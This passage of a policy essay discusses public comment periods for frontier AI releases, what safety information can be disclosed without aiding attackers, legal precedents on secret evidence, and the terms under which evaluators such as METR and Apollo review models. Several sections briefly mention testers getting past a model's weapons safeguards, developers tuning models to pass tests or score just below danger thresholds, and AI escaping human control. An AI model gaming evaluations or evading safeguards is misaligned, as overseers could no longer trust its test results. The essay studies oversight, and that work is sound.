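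A start-up with $6 million that spends $1 million a month would use up a sixth of its money during a 30-day wait, while OpenAI could keep selling its older models. Small companies also find it harder to recover from an unexpected delay, since they may have hired staff or promised customers a launch date. A fixed 30-day period could be easier for them to manage than a review that might take 12 days or 90.

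Delay is a particular problem for open-weight developers because researchers and businesses often want the weights to modify the model themselves. The developer could earn some revenue by offering the model on its own servers during the comment period, but these users would still have to wait for the weights, and a small developer might not be able to afford the servers. A legislature that required the wait could pay for the hosting, since the public would get much of the benefit.

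CyberScoop (2026) reports that one reason Trump gave for putting off the May draft was that it could hurt American companies in their competition with countries such as China. If a comment rule applied only to American developers, customers might switch to a foreign model during the wait. The American company would then lose sales, and the public would get less protection, because the foreign model could do the same harm.

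A law could reduce this problem by covering every company that offers a model in the United States, wherever it is based. That would work fairly well for hosted models, but much less well for weights that a foreign company published abroad, which Americans could download within hours.

How serious the problem is depends on how far behind the rivals are. If the closest one were three months behind, a 30-day delay would use up a third of an American developer's commercial lead, and a 760-day delay would put the developer far behind. Its technical lead would shrink less, because it could keep using the model in its own laboratory and working on the next one while it waited for permission to sell. If the law also required comment before internal use, the delay would slow the developer's research. A foreign rival would then have a real chance to catch up, although people who think AI research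 is moving too fast might welcome some of that delay.

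## What can safely be disclosed

Even a fast comment procedure is of little use if the notice leaves out what people need to know. Some of that information about a frontier model could also help criminals carry out attacks or help rivals catch up. It is sensible to consider, for each item, who could misuse it and how much the public would lose without it.

| Item | Who could misuse it? | What would the public lose without it? | What could the notice contain? |
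|---|---|---|---|
| Planned uses | Rivals, to copy a product | Most people couldn't tell whether the model would affect them | The uses in full, if necessary without customers' names |
| Capabilities | Rivals, and thieves deciding what is worth stealing | Commenters couldn't judge how much risk the model adds | General levels, compared with earlier models |
| Test results | Attackers, if the results point to a particular method; developers who want to train a model to pass | Nobody outside could check the developer's safety claims | Methods, overall scores and limitations, but not the hidden test questions |
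| Safeguards | Attackers looking for a way around them | Commenters couldn't tell whether the protection matched the risk | What the safeguards should stop, and how often independent testers got past them |
| Known failures | Attackers, until the developer fixes them | People couldn't protect themselves | Ordinary errors in full, exploitable ones in general terms |
| Release date | Rivals timing their own launches | Nobody would know how long they had to object | The earliest possible date |

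Known failures are the hardest item because they vary so much. If a transcription tool mishears drug names, hardly anyone can do harm with the error rate, and a nurse who knows about it can check the notes. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards against helping with weapons, publishing the method would mostly help attackers. But the public still needs to know that the testers found a serious weakness and whether the developer has fixed it.

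The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information about biological tests in much the same way. The Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, would publish a study's research question, general method, main findings and limitations. Its members would share detailed methods and full threat scenarios only with trusted experts, and specific weaknesses only with those who need to act on them.

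The Forum would also let developers publish less when the results are bad. If a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, the public might learn little more than its overall level of risk. Withholding the details makes sense, but the notices would then be least detailed for the models people have most reason to worry about. Readers might also learn to treat a less detailed notice as a bad sign, which would reveal some of what the developer was trying to withhold. A law could reduce both problems by setting a minimum level of detail for every model's notice.

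### Four reasons for secrecy

The best reason for secrecy is that attackers could misuse what is disclosed, but this applies only to fairly specific information, and usually only for a limited time. Once a developer has fixed a weakness in a model that runs on its own servers, it can describe the weakness with much less danger. For an open-weight model, the details may have to stay secret indefinitely.

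The risk of theft is a reason to hide how a developer guards its model's weights and to limit who can access them. Few of those security details would belong in a public notice anyway. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that others probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames. A volunteer tenants' group would struggle to do the same, so there is good reason not to give it the model, but that is not a good reason to withhold the findings.

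Trade secrets deserve some protection, since training methods are valuable and few commenters need to know them. But a developer might also call its failure rate commercially sensitive because customers would react badly to it. Safety is also an argument for some commercial secrecy. If a company has found a way to speed up AI research, publishing the method could help every other developer move faster, so people who fear a race between developers might want it kept secret even though that also protects the company's lead.

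Embarrassment is not a good reason to withhold information, so a developer is unlikely to admit that it is withholding something for that reason. When Cruise showed officials a video that ended before its robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, the missing part contained nothing useful to an attacker or a rival.

Other cases are less clear. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Most readers of the public version would probably have imagined a lower number, though the wording wasn't false and there is no evidence that Anthropic chose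 it to avoid embarrassment.

A law could require developers to state which reason applies to each omission, and let someone who has read the full text dispute that reason. California already requires developers to describe and justify their redactions, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check them.

### What the law does with secrets

The Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions. The most important here cover properly classified national security information, and trade secrets and confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, the business exemption has not required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm, as long as the company normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer's test results could easily qualify. An agency must still release whatever it can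 reasonably separate from the exempt parts, and a judge can read the withheld pages in private.

Agencies have less freedom to withhold evidence when they make rules. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit faulted the Federal Communications Commission for relying on staff studies about broadband over power lines that it had published only with parts blacked out. But the commission hadn't claimed that those parts were classified or trade secrets, so an AI agency might be able to withhold more.

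Environmental law has dealt with information that an agency can't release. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981) concerned ammunition stores that the Navy had built in Hawaii and that could hold nuclear weapons. The Navy found that the buildings would have no significant environmental effect, but it wouldn't say whether it planned to keep nuclear weapons there, because that was classified. As a compromise, an appeals court proposed that the Navy write a "hypothetical" impact statement, describing the effects of storing nuclear weapons at such a site without confirming that it would do so.

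The Supreme Court rejected the compromise because the National Environmental Policy Act doesn't mention hypothetical statements and makes the release of impact statements subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified material. The Court said the Navy still had to consider the environmental effects and might have to write a full statement that only its own officials would read.

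Outsiders can't enforce a duty if they don't know whether it applies. *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982), a summary in Environmental Law Reporter, describes a similar case in California in which the judge held that courts could not review whether the Navy had a proposal requiring a statement. The same could happen if the government refused to say whether it was reviewing an AI model. Congress could avoid this by writing something like the hypothetical statement into an AI law. For example, a developer might have to explain what would happen if thieves stole a model that was very good at hacking, without revealing how close its newest model was to having that ability.

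The Ninth Circuit was more sympathetic to public participation in a case about terrorism. In 2001 a utility asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to store spent fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted the environmental review to cover a terrorist attack. The NRC refused for four reasons, including that an attack was too remote a consequence of the licence and that a public process was the wrong place to discuss sensitive security matters.

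In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the NRC could not categorically refuse to consider terrorism. The court read *Weinberger* as allowing an agency to change its procedures to protect secrets, but not to skip the review. It also pointed out that the public can give an agency information even when the agency can't share its own. This is useful for AI because a hospital, for example, can describe what a cyberattack would do to its patients without seeing how well a model did on a hacking test.

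After the 2006 ruling, the NRC wrote a supplementary assessment, concluded that a full impact statement was unnecessary and withheld sensitive security information. The group asked to see that information in a closed hearing, but the Ninth Circuit decided in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011) that the law didn't require one. According to Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), another appeals court had disagreed with the 2006 ruling and held that the NRC didn't have to consider an airborne attack on a New Jersey reactor. An AI law would therefore need to state whether a review covers deliberate misuse, and who may see the evidence.

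### Annexes, cleared representatives and delay

An agency can publish a summary and put the sensitive material in a confidential annex. Until 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality's rules let agencies do this with classified parts of impact statements. In August 2026, five senators asked how the government decides to restrict AI models and requested an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

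Whoever writes the document also decides what goes in the annex, so an evaluator or judge should read both parts and be able to move material into the summary. Commenters could also use an annex to report weaknesses that are too dangerous to describe in an open docket.

A representative with a security clearance could read the annex and object on the public's behalf. Courts already use similar representatives. Since 2015, the American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint outside lawyers with clearances to argue for privacy. In Britain, special advocates represent people in hearings that involve secret evidence, but after reading it they generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent without permission.

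That restriction would be less of a problem for AI, where the representative would often ask general questions. A doctor chosen by patients' groups could read the results of a biological test and tell the agency that the volunteers had too little training for the result to mean much. She could tell the public only whether she was satisfied, but that would still be useful. Patients' groups would have to trust her, and the government could reject her by denying her a clearance.

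Members of Congress could also review information that can't safely be made public, since voters chose them and some already handle classified material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the evidence behind METR's November assessment. Few members could interpret training data, so they would need staff who could.

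Delayed publication suits weaknesses that a developer can fix. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, generally tells the developer about a serious security flaw first and publishes within 60 days. It decides case by case whether to give advance notice of other faults, such as flattering or manipulating users, based partly on whether publicity would help people choose a safer product. It may withhold dangerous details altogether, especially for open-weight models. The Frontier Model Forum suggests waiting until the developer has fixed a weakness or a set time, such as 12 months, has passed.

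Sixty days is longer than the 30-day comment period considered earlier, and about as long as OpenAI took to release GPT-5.6 after GPT-5.5. By the time the public read about a flaw, the comment period would be over and the developer might have released a newer model. The docket could at least record that evaluators had found a serious flaw and whether they had confirmed the repair. For an open-weight model, the developer should have to finish the repair before publishing the weights.

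### What outside evaluators can publish

Developers have recently begun to let outside evaluators see confidential material and publish their conclusions. The most revealing example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR data on its training runs, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

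METR could publish those conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers have a rough idea of what is missing.

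METR was able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Still, readers mostly have to take METR's word for the evidence. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts could have helped most with this kind of evidence. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress had sped up little. A commenter with only that information could neither confirm nor refute METR's estimate.

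Anthropic proposed that developers' own risk reports should let the public reach roughly the same conclusion as someone with all the information. The November redactions seem to fail that test, because readers can't reach METR's conclusion with much confidence from the published evidence.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment. Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can vouch for a company's books without publishing them because accountants largely agree on how to check them, but AI evaluators don't yet have agreed methods.

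The number of redactions in a report doesn't reliably show how much it leaves out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four developers and found that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had no specific redactions to discuss, but the earlier Anthropic report it reviewed relied heavily on private evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, which Anthropic had only summarised.

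OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators have also become more open. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. On 16 November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, whose staff will examine some of OpenAI's models and safety work from inside the company.

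Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Its terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not of findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined.

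The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are less useful for public comment. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. A comment law that required evaluators' findings in the docket would have to override this restriction. Otherwise, the evaluator couldn't publish its findings on an unreleased model until the comment period had ended.

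Access is a separate problem from redaction. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

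An evaluator can warn readers about evidence it saw but can't publish, but not about evidence it never saw. Transluce will at least report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and a law could require every evaluator to do the same.

### Favouritism and guesswork

Secret review also makes it harder to tell whether officials treat developers fairly. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government gave selected technology companies a preview of its unpublished framework in August but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A small developer may therefore waste money on the wrong tests, or discover only weeks before launch a problem that a larger rival knew to look for.

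The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* offers the best argument for this secrecy, which is that hostile governments and criminals could learn from a published framework what reviewers check and what they miss. The administration hasn't made this argument publicly. But the government could keep the test questions secret and still publish who conducts a review, how long it takes and how a developer can respond.

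The exact threshold for a dangerous model is harder to disclose safely, because a developer could then adjust a model to score just below it. If officials have to keep the threshold secret, they could brief all developers that might need a review on equal terms. That would be fairer to small developers, although the public would still know too little to comment on the threshold.

The senators' letter shows how little outsiders can learn about individual decisions, such as the one to restrict Anthropic's Fable. They asked how officials would treat developers with similar models consistently, how a company could rebut a finding, and how the government records the changes it asks developers to make. They didn't accuse anyone of favouritism, but without a record, even an honest official would have trouble showing that one company got better treatment than another for sound technical reasons.

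A short public log would make favouritism easier to detect. For each review, officials could list the developer, the dates, the outcome and a general description of any conditions. They could delay publication if the review itself had to stay secret temporarily. None of this information would help someone build a weapon or steal a model. If large companies regularly got an answer in two weeks and small ones waited two months, anyone could see the difference and ask officials to explain it.
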